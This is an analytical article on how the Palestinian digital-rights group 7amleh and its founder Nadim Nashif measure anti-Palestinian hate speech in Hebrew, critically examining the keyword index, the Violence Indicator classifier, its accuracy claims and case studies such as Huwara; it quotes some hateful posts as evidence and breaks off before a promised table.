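# Nadim Nashif and 7amleh's monitoring of hate speech in Hebrew: the Racism and Incitement Index and the Violence Indicator

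## Who Nadim Nashif and 7amleh are, and how the monitoring began

Nadim Nashif is a Palestinian campaigner for digital rights, meaning people's freedom to speak, organise and keep their privacy online. He founded and directs 7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, a non-profit in Haifa, northern Israel. Since 2017 7amleh has published the Racism and Incitement Index, a yearly count of racist, hateful and violent Hebrew posts about Palestinians and Arabs. In October 2023 it began using a language model, the Violence Indicator, to count these posts. Nashif also co-wrote a research paper on detecting offensive Hebrew automatically.

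Before he took up the subject, Nashif worked with young people. He founded Baladna, an association for Arab youth, and coordinated the youth wing of Balad, an Arab political party in Israel, according to the biography in his Al-Shabaka policy memo, *The Rise in Hate Speech Targeting Palestinians in Israeli Social Media*. 7amleh dates from 2013, according to its GlobalGiving fundraising page, *7amleh- Arab Center for Social Media Advancement*, and its team works across Jerusalem, Gaza, the West Bank and Israel. Its name is Arabic for "campaign". The 7 stands for a throaty h that the Latin alphabet lacks, and English speakers usually say "hamleh".

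7amleh is mainly a campaigning organisation. It trains activists, runs advocacy campaigns and does research, according to its *About Us*. Among its successes in the first half of 2026, 7amleh (2026) listed corrections to place names in the occupied West Bank on Microsoft's maps. It also brought Palestinian speakers before the shareholders of Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. 7amleh is therefore a party to the dispute it measures, which is a good reason to look closely at how it produces its numbers. That doesn't justify dismissing them, since advocacy groups often collect data that nobody else does.

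7amleh uses the monitoring to argue that social media companies remove or restrict too much Palestinian speech and leave up too much Hebrew incitement against Palestinians. Nashif was already making both arguments about Facebook when 7amleh (2018) released its figures for 2017, and he accused the company of sharing in the Israeli government's "double standards".

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, as a post calling Arabs vermin does. Incitement urges others to do harm, such as by telling readers to burn the shops in a named Arab town tonight. Under-enforcement means leaving up content that breaks a platform's rules, and over-enforcement means removing or restricting content that doesn't, such as a news photograph of a funeral. A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories after training on examples that people have labelled, as an email spam filter does.

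The boundaries of these categories are less clear than the examples suggest. Ahmad Qadi, who heads 7amleh's monitoring department, discussed this in an interview for the Association for Progressive Communications' *Hashtag Palestine 2023 Annual Report by 7amleh*. 7amleh is a member of the association. Qadi said that there is good literature on violent content and incitement but no consensus on what the terms cover. For example, Palestinians may call someone who dies in a car accident a *shaheed*, a martyr, and Qadi complained that Meta banned the word because it considered only the political meaning.

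### The keyword index, 2016 to 2022

7amleh began the index partly to respond to what it described as an Israeli campaign to blame Palestinians for online incitement. Counting Hebrew posts would show how much incitement Israelis directed at Palestinians. The first edition, which covered 2016, reported more than 200 criminal files against Arab and Palestinian activists for incitement on the internet and almost none against Israelis (7amleh, 2017).

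7amleh obtained the posts through Vigo, an Israeli social media monitoring company in the Yifat Group. For the 2017 edition it also cooperated with the Berl Katznelson Foundation, an Israeli foundation that published its own reports on hate speech using Vigo's technology. According to the Jerusalem Post, the system behind those reports monitored more than half a million items an hour. Vigo also collected the data for 2019 and 2020, but 7amleh did not name a collector in its announcements for 2021 and 2022. Using Vigo helps 7amleh's credibility somewhat, because a commercial Israeli firm had no obvious motive to inflate the totals, but it is weaker evidence that the search was a good one.

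The search relied on a list of words. For 2016, Vigo used more than 100 Hebrew insults and familiar phrases of incitement. For 2017, 7amleh described a list of 100 "expressions, names and personalities". 7amleh's *Index of Racism and Incitement 2019* (2020) explains that the index tracks the "intersection" of racist and violent words with Arabs and Palestinians. In practice, a post is counted if it contains a violent or racist word from the list and also refers to Arabs or Palestinians, or to a person or body associated with them. 7amleh's announcements include neither the list nor an estimate of how often this method picks out the wrong post.

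Suppose a football fan writes in Hebrew, "Anyone who shouts 'death to Arabs' in a stadium should lose his season ticket." A search of this kind would count the post because it contains "death" and "Arabs", although the writer is condemning racism. If someone replied, "We know which bus they take home," the search would miss the threat, because "bus" isn't on any list of violent words and "they" doesn't name a group. Adding "bus" to the list would mostly bring in harmless posts, such as complaints about timetables.

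Real posts raise the same difficulty. 7amleh's later *Racism and Incitement Index 2024* reproduces one that argues for the "transfer", or expulsion, of the Arabs of the West Bank. The passage contains no insult, and its writer insists that "Transfer is not a vulgar word." The old search would have caught it only if someone had listed "transfer" as a search term.

In his memo for Al-Shabaka, Nashif objects that Israeli systems for policing social media pick out Palestinians by matching their age, gender and location with keywords such as "resistance" and "martyr". As an example of where this attitude to language leads, he cites Dareen Tatour, a poet who spent nearly three years under house arrest and five months in prison after posting a poem that called on Palestinians to "resist". A wrong match does far more harm there than in the index, where it only changes a total by one. But both have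 the same technical weakness, because the presence of a listed word is little evidence of what the writer meant by it.

With that in mind, these are the totals that 7amleh announced.

| Year | Posts counted | One every | Share of posts about Arabs and Palestinians | On Facebook | On Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 280,000 | 113 seconds | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 675,000 | 46 seconds | – | most | – |
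| 2017 | 445,000 | 71 seconds | 1 in 9 | 82% | 7% |
| 2018 | 474,250 | 66 seconds | 1 in 10 | 66% | 16% |
| 2019 | 495,000 | 64 seconds | 1 in 11 | 41% | 30% |
| 2020 | 574,000 | 55 seconds | 1 in 10 | 19% | 61% |
| 2021 | 620,000 | 51 seconds | 11% | 19% | 58% |
| 2022 | 685,000 | 46 seconds | – | 20% | 51% |

The "one every" column is the length of the year divided by the total, so it adds no new information. 7amleh published these figures for 2016 to 2019, and the others are calculated the same way. They made good headlines, though, and the 66 and 71 seconds were quoted more widely than the totals.

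The count fell by about a third between 2016 and 2017, then rose every year through 2022, by 54% in all. By then it was almost exactly back at its 2016 level, at one post every 46 seconds. 7amleh acknowledged the drop in the text of its announcement, under a headline about "heightened" incitement.

The share of posts counted as hostile was about the same in 2017 (one in nine) and 2021 (11%). 7amleh described the 11% as a share of "overall speech online", but presumably meant speech about Arabs and Palestinians, as in other years. If the 445,000 hostile posts in 2017 were a ninth of the total, there were about 4 million posts about Arabs and Palestinians that year. The same calculation gives 5.6 million for 2021. Nearly all of the growth in hostile posts between those two years therefore came from an increase in posts about Arabs and Palestinians, and very little came from those posts becoming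 more hostile on average. The total is what matters to the people targeted, and it did rise, but the series is weak evidence that Hebrew speakers were growing more racist.

Nashif's own summary blurs this measure. *The Index of Racism and Incitement in Israeli Social Media 2018*, published by 7amleh in 2019, reported that one in ten posts *about* Arabs contained an insult or an invitation to violence. His memo for Al-Shabaka describes this as one in ten posts *against* Arabs, containing hate speech or calls for "such violence as rape and murder". The index's figure can include a post that contains only a curse, which the memo's wording makes sound like a crime.

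Much of what Vigo counted was cursing. The *Index of Racism and Incitement 2022* (2023) classes 41% of that year's 685,000 posts as insults, 39% as racist speech and 20%, or roughly 137,000 posts, as inciting language. That was the first year for which 7amleh's announcement broke down the whole total. Politicians drew much of the abuse from the start. In 2016, five of them were the targets of up to 170,000 of the 675,000 posts, led by the Knesset member Haneen Zoabi with 60,000. Some of those posts called for murder. Others may have been the sort of abuse that politicians everywhere receive and platforms often allow, but the published totals do not separate the two.

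The index also may not have measured the same thing each year. In three years, Facebook's share of the posts it counted fell from 82% (about 365,000) to 19% (about 109,000), while Twitter's rose from 7% (about 31,000) to 61% (about 350,000). Political argument in Hebrew may have moved from Facebook to Twitter. But Facebook also restricted outside companies' access to its data in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so the monitoring firm may have found fewer posts there because it could see less of the site. 7amleh's announcements don't include enough information to tell how much each factor contributed.

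7amleh also changed the unit it counted. It counted "posts" up to 2019, but its *Racism and Incitement Index 2020* (2021) reported a total of 574,000 "conversations", though the organisation went on using both words. By 2022, comments under online articles made up 26% of the count, so about 178,000 of that year's items were not on a social network in the usual sense. Errors in the reported totals are minor by comparison. 7amleh gave the 2018 total as 474,250 and a year later as 464,000, and it once gave the 2019 total as the figure for 2020.

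The index still has some value. It finds hundreds of thousands of matches a year, so even if many are errors, a great deal of hostile Hebrew writing about Palestinians remains. The timing of the peaks is also plausible. In 7amleh's *Racism and Incitement Index 2021* (2022), they fall around the Israeli election in March and the violence of April and May, when Nashif said that Israelis were also using social media to organise attacks. The announcements don't include figures for how many of the posts users had reported or how many the platforms took down, so the totals can't show much about enforcement.

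### How 7or handles a report

By then 7amleh had opened a second channel that does follow individual posts. TRT World's *New platform to monitor violations against Palestinian digital rights* reported that 7amleh launched 7or, the Palestinian Observatory of Digital Rights Violations, on 1 November 2021. The name is an Arabic acronym for digital rights and also means "free". People use it to report both of the problems Nashif alleges. Al-Monitor's *New platform to monitor digital rights violations in Palestine* (2021) listed suspended accounts and deleted content among the complaints, along with defamation, hacking and false news.

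7amleh's *The Palestinian Observatory of Digital Rights Violations (7or)* sets out the fixed steps for handling a report. The user fills in a form, and a pop-up message confirms that it has arrived. Staff then check the report and write back if something is missing. Qadi told APC that they ask for the user's details, links and screenshots to verify the case. If they escalate it, they ask the company concerned either to remove a violent post or to restore something it took down wrongly. 7amleh adds the case to its public graphs and tells the user the outcome. Users who want psychological or legal help can get a referral.

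Escalation works because 7amleh has contacts inside the companies. Qadi described it as a trusted partner of Meta, X (formerly Twitter), YouTube and TikTok. In January 2026 TikTok removed the account of the Gaza journalist Bisan Odeh. 7amleh took the case directly to the company, and the account was back the same day. An ordinary user's appeal might well have gone differently, so escalated cases don't reliably show how platforms treat other users.

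*Hashtag Palestine 2025* (Qadi, 2026) recorded 2,910 reports of harmful content in 2025, of which 7amleh escalated 1,271, and 538 reports of censorship, of which it escalated 295. It gives no breakdown of why staff held the rest back. Some may have been duplicates or lacked evidence, and some may have concerned posts that were unpleasant but within the rules.

A 7or case exists only because somebody saw a post or lost an account, knew about 7amleh and reported it, so the number of cases depends partly on how well known 7amleh is and can't be used to estimate the total number of hateful posts in Hebrew. An automated program can search far more material without waiting for complaints, but no person reads most of the posts it counts. The Violence Indicator's Hebrew total for 2025 was 125,947 posts. Qadi told APC that his team had reviewed thousands of samples but could not review hundreds of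 thousands. With a 7or case, someone has looked at the evidence, and the company may also respond if 7amleh escalates the case.

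## How the Violence Indicator collects and classifies Hebrew posts

The Violence Indicator collects posts from X and Facebook, uses one set of models to identify which are hateful and on what grounds, and then uses larger language models to sort them into finer categories. 7amleh described this procedure in a short method section of its 2024 index, published in March 2025. The totals 7amleh announces are counts of posts the models flagged, so their meaning depends on which posts were collected and how often the models were wrong.

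### Collecting the posts

For X, 7amleh keeps a list of hateful and violent keywords and hashtags and collects posts that contain them. For Facebook, it collects posts from a list of hundreds of pages, along with the comments on those posts. The index does not include the keywords or the names of the pages.

Every post collected from X contains a word that 7amleh considers hateful or violent, so it is more likely to be hostile than an ordinary tweet. The Facebook sample has no such filter, but it depends on which pages are chosen, since a far-right politician's page attracts different comments from a weather service's. A higher count on X could therefore be due to the keyword search as much as to the site itself.

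Unlike the older index, the Facebook method can pick up threats that contain no listed word, such as the one about the bus.

X changed its data access rules in January 2024, and 7amleh warned readers not to interpret any later fall in the count as a fall in hate speech. From September, higher costs also changed how much 7amleh collected.

### What counts as hateful or violent

7amleh's definition of violent content covers direct calls for violence and statements "hoping for harm" or approving of violence. Its definition of hate speech covers any "discriminatory or pejorative" communication that expresses or encourages hatred of people because of their identity, including their race, religion, gender or political opinion. A post can count as hate speech without calling for violence.

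Under this definition, "Burn the village down tonight" counts, as does "Good, one fewer" posted under a report of a death. "Left-wingers are scum" may also count. The first might interest the police, while the last is common in political arguments and many platforms would leave it up. According to 7amleh, the most frequent words in the content flagged in 2024 include "murder", "massacre" and "to destroy", but also "idiot", "scum" and "lies".

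A monitor of anti-Palestinian hatred has good reason to use a broad definition. When rockets killed or injured Palestinian citizens of Israel during the war, some Israelis replied with phrases such as "Great fun" and "They deserve it." Those replies don't call for violence, but they express the hatred that the monitor is meant to track. Because the definition is broad, the total can't be read as the number of calls for violence or the number of posts that break a platform's rules.

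7amleh's own classifiers label a text as hateful or not and classify its motive as political, racial, religious, gender-based or other. Large language models "similar to GPT models" then make finer distinctions. Qadi reported the 2025 results under hate speech, incitement, insults, smearing and others. He also wrote that 7amleh's team annotated the data used to train the tool's models.

The 2024 index estimates the system's accuracy, the share of all posts, hateful and harmless, that it classifies correctly, at 84%. 7amleh does not say how many posts it tested, who labelled them, or whether the figure covers identifying a post's motive as well as deciding whether it is hateful. The index gives no precision figure or breakdown of the errors, and Qadi's report on 2025 gives no accuracy figure.

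### The 2023 corpus

Nashif and three researchers from Birzeit University in the West Bank co-wrote a paper on a much better documented attempt at the same task. In *Offensive Hebrew Corpus and Detection using BERT*, Hamad, Jarrar and colleagues (2023) used 55 Hebrew keywords to collect 15,881 tweets from December 2020 and January 2021. Some of the keywords were violent, such as "slaughter" and "let it burn", while others only named a topic, such as "Gaza", "settler" and "Muslim". The published sample of keywords gives the Hebrew word for "enthusiasm" as the term for Hamas, whose name means "enthusiasm" in Arabic, so either the table or the search itself contained a translation error.

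Three graduate students labelled the tweets, and an expert reviewed their work. The students were Palestinians living in Haifa who spoke Arabic and Hebrew and knew Israeli politics well. According to the paper, each student labelled about 5,300 tweets. But according to the slides that Hamad and colleagues presented that December, each student labelled 2,000 and the expert labelled the remaining 9,000, which was most of them.

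The annotators found 1,200 offensive tweets, or 7.6% of the total. They labelled 631 as hate, 454 as violence, 124 as abuse and 4 as pornographic, with some tweets getting more than one label. In one example of hate, the writer tells Ahmad Tibi, a Palestinian member of the Knesset, that he is an Arab nationalist who wants the destruction of Israel as a Jewish state. Another annotator might have called that a political accusation. Hamad and colleagues acknowledge that one community may find offensive what another doesn't.

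Researchers usually check labels by having several people label the same texts independently and measuring how often they agree. Hamad and colleagues could not do this fully because the students were no longer available, so they asked another bilingual speaker to review 3,355 of the tweets, including all the offensive ones. The reviewer made only 73 changes to the offensive labels, which Hamad and colleagues treat as a sign of high agreement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewing someone else's labels tends to produce fewer disagreements than labeling the texts independently.

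Hamad and colleagues combined the 1,200 offensive tweets with 1,300 harmless ones and held back 500 of the 2,500 for testing. They further trained two existing Hebrew language models, HeBERT and AlephBERT, on the other 2,000. AlephBERT did better, classifying 68% of the test tweets correctly, compared with about 52% for labelling every tweet harmless. It scored 86% when they trained and tested it on OLaH, a set of about 2,000 Facebook comments labelled by Israeli researchers. The tweets may have been harder to judge, or their labels less consistent. A model trained on OLaH classified only 57% of the tweets correctly, so a good score on one Hebrew dataset is a poor guide to performance on another.

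The paper shows how hard the task was in the year 7amleh launched the Violence Indicator, but the 68% is not the tool's score. Neither the paper nor SinaLab's *Hebrew Corpus* page, which offers the tweets for download, mentions the tool, and Qadi doesn't name the data that 7amleh's team annotated.

Later work suggests that detecting offensive speech in Hebrew is still difficult. In *Towards Safer Hebrew Communication*, Vanetik, Liberov and colleagues (2025) describe Hebrew as short of data for this task, and their best model was 77% accurate on OLaH. When they prompted a language model to find implicit offence, it flagged so many harmless figures of speech and emotional comments that they kept only explicit offence in their dataset. A system that counts hateful posts in wartime arguments could easily make the same mistake.

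Better Hebrew models now exist. *HalleluBERT* (2025) introduced a large model trained from scratch on Hebrew web text, although its developers tested it on recognising names and judging sentiment, not on detecting hate speech. The general-purpose models of 2026 are probably even better at reading hostile Hebrew. Without a published test, it is unknown how much 7amleh's system has gained from these advances.

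### How many of the flags are correct

Accuracy is also a poor guide to precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, unless the base rate is known. A program that labeled every tweet in the 2023 corpus harmless would have been 92.4% accurate without detecting any hateful tweets.

The table below is an illustrative calculation, not one that 7amleh has published. It assumes that a model classifies one million posts and is right about 84% of the hateful ones and 84% of the harmless ones.

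| Base rate | Hateful posts | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | 76,000 | 63,840 | 147,840 | 211,680 | 30% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 420,000 | 80,000 | 500,000 | 84% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 840,000 | 0 | 840,000 | 100% |

At the base rate of the 2023 corpus, about 70% of the posts the model flags are not hateful, and it flags nearly three times as many posts as there are hateful ones. This is because harmless posts are so common that even the small share the model wrongly flags outnumbers the hateful posts. At a base rate of 50%, the number of flagged posts exactly matches the number of hateful posts, because the model wrongly flags as many posts as it misses.

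The share of hateful posts among those the Violence Indicator collects from X is probably well above 7.6%, because 7amleh searches for hateful words and has done so mostly during a war, whereas Hamad and colleagues searched partly for neutral words and in a quieter period. The share among comments on Facebook pages may be closer to 7.6%. 7amleh's *Votes under Suspicion*, a study of the October 2026 election, found incitement or racism against Palestinian citizens of Israel in 6.7% of Hebrew posts and comments. That study used an AI language model, which 7amleh doesn't name in its summary, and people reviewed part of the sample. The model in the table would flag 16% of posts even if none were hateful, so its error rates don't describe that study well either.

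The model in the table also fits the Violence Indicator's first detailed results poorly. 7amleh (2023) collected 120,000 posts between 7 and 18 October 2023 and flagged more than 103,000 of them, or 86%. The model would flag at most 84%, or 100,800 posts, and only if every post were hateful, so the 84% figure can't describe that run in the way the model assumes.

The 84% figure could still be true as an average over both kinds of post. In that case the system misclassified 16% of the 120,000 posts, or 19,200. Even if every error was a harmless post that it flagged, about 83,800 of the 103,000 flags would be correct, a precision of 81%, which would be a good result for 7amleh. But 7amleh published the 84% figure some 17 months later, alongside its results for 2024, and the system may have changed in between. The system flagged 86% of the posts, but so would a model that flagged nearly everything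 regardless of content.

### Whom the posts attack

Even a correctly flagged post may not be against Palestinians. The older index required a reference to Arabs, Palestinians or someone associated with them, but the method section for 2024 includes no such requirement. It describes classifying whether a text is hateful and what motivated it, but not identifying whom it attacks. 7amleh nevertheless announced the results under the headline "Over 12 Million Violent Posts Against Palestinians".

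A post's motive is a poor guide to its target. The index defines a political motive as "opposition to or support for a political ideology, group, or figure," which covers both Israelis who want Gaza flattened and Israelis who wish the prime minister dead. About 70% of the content flagged in 2024 fell into this category. 7amleh links the year's largest spike, in June, to intense Israeli discussion of a US-proposed deal on Gaza. Israelis presumably abused one another as well as Palestinians in that discussion.

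The 2023 corpus contains abuse of this kind, even though many of its keywords concerned Arabs and Palestinians. One tweet curses the Israeli journalist Ilana Dayan as depraved and a liar. Another calls Avi Bitton a leftist and a traitor who is paid to bring down the right-wing government and bring Arab parties to power. The annotators listed both Bitton and the Arab parties as targets of the second tweet, which seems reasonable, but a classifier that records only motive would not distinguish between the two targets.

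Much of the flagged content probably concerns Palestinians. 7amleh says the content mentions Arabs, Muslims, Palestinians, Gaza, Hamas and Iran. But a post can mention one of these without targeting it, as in "Go and live with Hamas, traitors", which attacks Israelis.

7amleh had the same problem when it looked for hatred of Palestinians in Jerusalem. Its search terms included "Arabs from Jerusalem" and the names of Palestinian neighbourhoods, but also "Jerusalemites", "the Old City" and "Jews from Jerusalem". It described the 8,484 posts it found as targeting Palestinian Jerusalemites.

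The effect on the headline figure could be large. For example, if 84% of flagged posts were hateful and three quarters of those attacked Palestinians, only 63% of flagged posts would match the description "against Palestinians". The three quarters is hypothetical, since 7amleh has given no figure for calculating the real share. The description has also varied. 7amleh's *Racism and Incitement Index* (2024), which covers 2023, includes hatred of advocates for Palestinian rights, some of whom are Jewish Israelis.

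People can label targets, though they find parts of the task difficult. Hamad and colleagues had their annotators record a target for each offensive tweet, and the reviewer changed 88 of those entries, more than for any other label. Liebeskind, Vanetik and Litvak (2024), in *From Linguistics to Practice*, asked two native Hebrew speakers to label 450 texts independently. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.49 on whether a text had a target and 0.84 on whether the target was an individual or a group. The second question is closer to what 7amleh would need to know.

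## What the monitoring has reported since 2023

The Violence Indicator flagged more than 10 million Hebrew posts for 2023, about 12.5 million for 2024 and about 126,000 for 2025. These totals can't show whether hatred of Palestinians rose or fell, because 7amleh changed what it collected. 7amleh has also studied Hebrew posts around the 2023 settler attack on the West Bank town of Huwara, the Israeli election of October 2026 and the olive harvest that autumn. The election study is easier to interpret than the yearly totals, and the other two studies are relevant to Nashif's claim that online incitement leads to attacks.

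### The yearly totals

| Year | Posts and comments flagged | Average per minute | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over 10 million | 19 before 7 October, 23 after | Violence Indicator on three platforms |
| 2024 | 12,482,041 | 23.6 | Violence Indicator on X and Facebook, with changes to collection in January and September |
| 2025 | 125,947 | 0.24 | Violence Indicator on X and Facebook, amount collected not stated |

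The rate of 19 a minute comes from *Increased Hebrew Incitement Against Palestinians Aligns With Israeli Aggression on Gaza* (2024), an account of the 2023 index by the fact-checking site Misbar. The rate of 0.24 a minute is the 2025 total divided by the number of minutes in the year.

The old keyword index counted 685,000 posts in 2022, or 1.3 a minute. 7amleh dates about 7 million of the 2023 posts to January through September, before the war began, when the rate was already nearly 15 times as high as in 2022. A fifteenfold rise in hostile posting is hard to believe, so most of the increase probably came from the new way of counting. Hostile posting may well have grown too in those months, which included the attack on Huwara and an Israeli assault on Jenin. 7amleh launched the Violence Indicator only in October, so it presumably ran the tool on older posts to cover the earlier months. According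 to Misbar, the 2023 index still reported a significant increase over 2022.

The first weeks of the war show how much the total depends on how many posts 7amleh collects. Between 7 and 18 October 2023, 7amleh flagged 103,000 posts, or about 6 a minute. By 14 November, 7amleh (2023) had passed one million, adding about 900,000 in 27 days, or 23 a minute. 7amleh had probably started collecting more posts, since Israelis are unlikely to have posted hatred at nearly four times the rate of the 12 days after the Hamas attack.

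The rate then barely changed, averaging 23 a minute in the last three months of 2023 and 23.6 in 2024. 7amleh announced the 2024 total as "an alarming increase". The yearly total did rise by up to a quarter, but mainly because 2024 had twelve months at the wartime rate and 2023 had fewer than three. 7amleh had warned that falls in the count after January 2024 might only reflect X's new rules on data access, and the same caution applies to rises.

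In 2025 the count fell by 99%, to about one post every four minutes. A real fall of that size is implausible, because the war in Gaza went on until October of that year. The most obvious explanations are X's rules and the rising cost of collection, both of which 7amleh had reported in its 2024 index. X's rules can't be the whole explanation, because the counts from X and Facebook both fell by about 99%. Higher costs might have led 7amleh to collect less from both sites, but Qadi does not explain the fall. 7amleh's press release for Qadi's report gives the new total without mentioning the previous year's 12 million. 7amleh doesn't seem to have published a separate index for 2025. Its mid-year report described the Hebrew and Arabic indicators as still running, so it had not switched the tool off early in the year.

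The posts flagged in 2024 drew 187 million interactions, an average of 15 each, while those flagged in 2025 drew 6.9 million, an average of 55 each. The higher average may mean that 7amleh kept collecting widely read posts but dropped many of the obscure comments beneath them.

Reports from the public also make a real 99% fall unlikely. In 2023, 7amleh documented 2,749 cases of violent or hateful Hebrew content through 7or. In 2025, it received 2,910 reports of harmful content in Hebrew and other languages. These numbers depend on who chooses to report, but users would presumably have found much less to report if nearly all the hostile posts had disappeared. Reports dropped later. 7amleh's *July - September 2026 Quarterly Report* lists 308 violations for those three months, counting censorship as well as harmful content, compared with an average of 863 a quarter in 2025.

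### What the flagged posts contained

7amleh's breakdowns by motive have the same problem. In November 2023 it classed 68% of the flagged posts as political or nationalist and 29% as racist. The shares were almost the same in 2024, when it classed 8,724,630 posts (70%) under a political motive, 3,520,305 (28%) under a racial one, 83,553 under gender and 110,026 under "other".

The 2025 figures look very different. Qadi attributes 57,208 posts to ethnicity (45%), 28,374 to geography (23%) and 27,808 to politics (22%), with small numbers for religion and gender. The categories add up to about 6,000 posts fewer than the total. Geography wasn't among the motives in 2024, and Qadi doesn't define it. A post wishing death on everyone in Gaza might have counted as political in 2024 and geographic in 2025, so the drop in political hatred may be mostly due to the change in categories.

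Qadi also classifies 83,098 of the 2025 posts as incitement (66%), 33,732 as hate speech (27%) and 8,632 as insults (7%), with a few hundred others. In 2022 the old index classed only 20% of posts as inciting and 41% as insults. The difference may not reflect a change in how Israelis write about Palestinians, because a different system sorted a different sample. Qadi also doesn't define incitement. Under 7amleh's 2024 definitions, hoping for harm was enough to make a post violent. If the tool still works that way, the 83,098 could include posts such as "I hope Gaza burns" as well as posts that tell people to burn something.

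Anyone can check who wrote the posts that 7amleh reproduces, and judge what they meant, without relying on the model. According to Misbar, the 2023 index includes one in which Nissim Vaturi, a member of the Knesset, called for erasing Gaza. In another, the minister Israel Katz wrote that civilians in Gaza would not get a drop of water or a single battery "until they leave the world". Each post adds only one to the total, although a minister's post probably matters more than thousands of anonymous curses.

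7amleh doesn't always describe its own findings accurately. For the 2024 index, it found 9,289 posts gloating over the rockets that hit Palestinian towns inside Israel, a number it said was not necessarily representative. A few months later, its mid-year report described them as posts celebrating "the killing of Palestinians in airstrikes", which changes both the victims and the weapons.

### The 2026 election study

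7amleh collected 30,808 Hebrew posts and 12,037 Arabic posts, with their comments, from Facebook, X and TikTok for *Votes under Suspicion*. People reviewed part of the sample. The study ran from 1 August to election day, 27 October 2026.

7amleh classed 6.7% of Hebrew content as incitement or racism against Palestinian citizens of Israel. This content included accusations that they were disloyal or supported terrorism, racist stereotypes, and descriptions of Palestinians as an "internal enemy". Some posts called for expulsion or violence.

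A rate like this is more useful than a total because it accounts for how many posts 7amleh collected. Suppose that 7% of posts are hateful in two successive years, but 7amleh collects 100,000 posts in the first year and only 10,000 in the second. The total falls by 90%, from 7,000 to 700, even though the rate hasn't changed. 7amleh did not publish the number of posts it collected in 2024 and 2025 beside the number it flagged, so readers can't see how much of the fall came from collecting less.

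The election study's 6.7% depends on which posts were sampled. It isn't comparable with the old index's one in ten, which was a share of posts about Arabs and Palestinians, while the election study sampled Hebrew election content in general. The share among election posts that mentioned Arabs was presumably higher than 6.7%.

The study's other main figure concerns such a subset. Of the Hebrew content that discussed whether Arab parties should join the governing coalition, 43% contained hostile rhetoric. That is more than six times the overall rate, but hostile rhetoric is a broader category than incitement or racism. It can include ordinary election criticism, such as "This party would wreck any government it joined", as well as racist statements, such as "Arabs in the cabinet means terrorists in the cabinet". The 43% is good evidence that the subject attracted hostility, but weaker evidence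 of how much of that hostility was racist.

The study also shows whom the content attacks, which the yearly totals do not reliably do. If 7amleh repeated the study at the next election with the same pages, search terms and model, comparing the two rates would be a reasonable way to look for a trend.

### Huwara and the claim that posts lead to attacks

In November 2023 Nashif told 7amleh's readers that hateful posts "can translate into real-world attacks", and that incitement on X had "led to organized attacks by Israeli settlers". The first statement is surely true of some posts. The second is a stronger claim, that incitement on X caused attacks, and Huwara is the main case for it.

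On 26 February 2023 a Palestinian gunman killed two settlers as they drove through Huwara. Hundreds of settlers came that night and burned homes and cars. One Palestinian died and dozens were injured. The Intercept's *Anti-Palestinian Hate on Social Media Is Growing, Says a Facebook Partner* (2023) reported that people had publicly called for an attack on the town beforehand. Bezalel Smotrich, Israel's finance minister, liked a tweet that called "to wipe out the village of Huwara today".

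7amleh (2023) collected 15,250 Hebrew tweets from January to March that contained the hashtag "Huwara" or "Wipe out Huwara". It ran them through a sentiment analysis algorithm, which labels the tone of a text as positive or negative, and classed 80.2% as negative content against the town and its residents.

Negative tone does not reliably indicate incitement. Many people wrote negative posts criticizing the attack, along the lines of "What the settlers did in Huwara is a disgrace", and The Intercept noted that critics widely condemned it as a "pogrom". A post can also praise arson in a positive tone, as in "Well done to the heroes of Huwara". 7amleh's own 2023 index reported that many writers of violent posts expressed positive feelings about them. The algorithm could therefore have counted the attack's critics and missed some of its supporters.

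7amleh overstated the finding when repeating it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2023), 7amleh's advocacy officer for the European Union, wrote in *The Real-World Impact of Online Incitement on Palestinians and Other Vulnerable Communities* that more than 80% of the tweets included content that "incited violence, racism, and hatred" against the people of Huwara. A sentiment score can't support that wording. The second hashtag is itself a call for destruction, and some of the tweets were certainly incitement, but the study doesn't establish how many were.

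Only tweets posted before the attack could have helped to cause it. 7amleh reported an average of 188 negative tweets a day from the day of the attack, which it dated to the night of 27 February, to the end of March. That is about 6,200 tweets over 33 days. The full study found about 12,200, so about 6,000 were posted between 1 January and 26 February. If most of those came before the shooting, hostility towards Huwara was already building up, but if most came on 26 February, they may have been reactions to the shooting or to the attack itself. In announcing its 2023 index, 7amleh dated the attack to 26 February, so it seems to have counted some tweets posted during the attack as coming before it.

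The calls for an attack that evening support Nashif's argument better than the 80% figure does. They named a place, at least one gave a time, and hundreds of people then went there. Even so, the shooting probably set off both the posts and the attack. Some settlers would likely have gone to Huwara without Twitter, though the posts may have brought more of them. A count of tweets can't show how many more. That would take evidence of how the attackers organised, such as messages or court records.

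### The olive harvest

Settlers attack Palestinian farmers every autumn, when whole families are out in the groves. For 7amleh's *Harvest of Incitement*, published in November 2026, researchers read 52 public Hebrew posts on Facebook, most of them from the first half of October, and described them as a sample of a wider phenomenon. The sample was small enough for people to read every post, which avoids most of the problems of the automated count.

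Much of the hostility in the sample was directed at the activists who accompany the farmers. In 34 posts, users called them foreign "anarchists" who stage "provocations", and in 32, users demanded that they be deported, arrested or restricted. In other posts, users called the farmers terrorists or "the enemy". One post explicitly called for live ammunition against harvesters. Three accounts drew 78% of all interactions with the posts, so a platform that wanted to act would have had few accounts to review.

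The material that came closest to organising action was outside the sample of 52. 7amleh also documented posters urging settlers to reach the groves before the farmers and stop the harvest. In a settler WhatsApp channel, someone called on the army to close off the harvesting area at the village of Deir Jarir. Such campaigns aren't new, and other groups have reported them too. *Summary of the 2023 olive harvest season*, by the Israeli human rights group Yesh Din, describes how false claims that harvesters were out to attack settlers spread in Israeli social media groups, along with calls to stop the harvest.

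The Facebook posts named five villages. 7amleh found reports of settler attacks or disruptions to the harvest in four of them: Duma, Deir Istiya, Burin and Asira al-Qibliya. How strongly this supports Nashif depends on how many villages suffered attacks without being named.

The background rate of settler attacks is high. The Electronic Intifada's *Olive harvest season marked with assault by Jewish settlers* cites a UN count of more than 85 harvest-related attacks across 50 towns and villages in the first two weeks of the 2025 season. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Surging Israeli settler violence hurts West Bank journalists* (2025), the UN recorded more than 260 settler attacks of all kinds in October 2025, the most in any month since its records began in 2006. +972 Magazine's *Settler terror devastates West Bank olive harvest* (2025) reported that attacks on harvesters,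 thefts and the destruction of trees affected 27 villages in the first week of the harvest.

The table below shows how likely attacks on four of the five villages would be if naming a village had no effect and the attacks were independent of one another.

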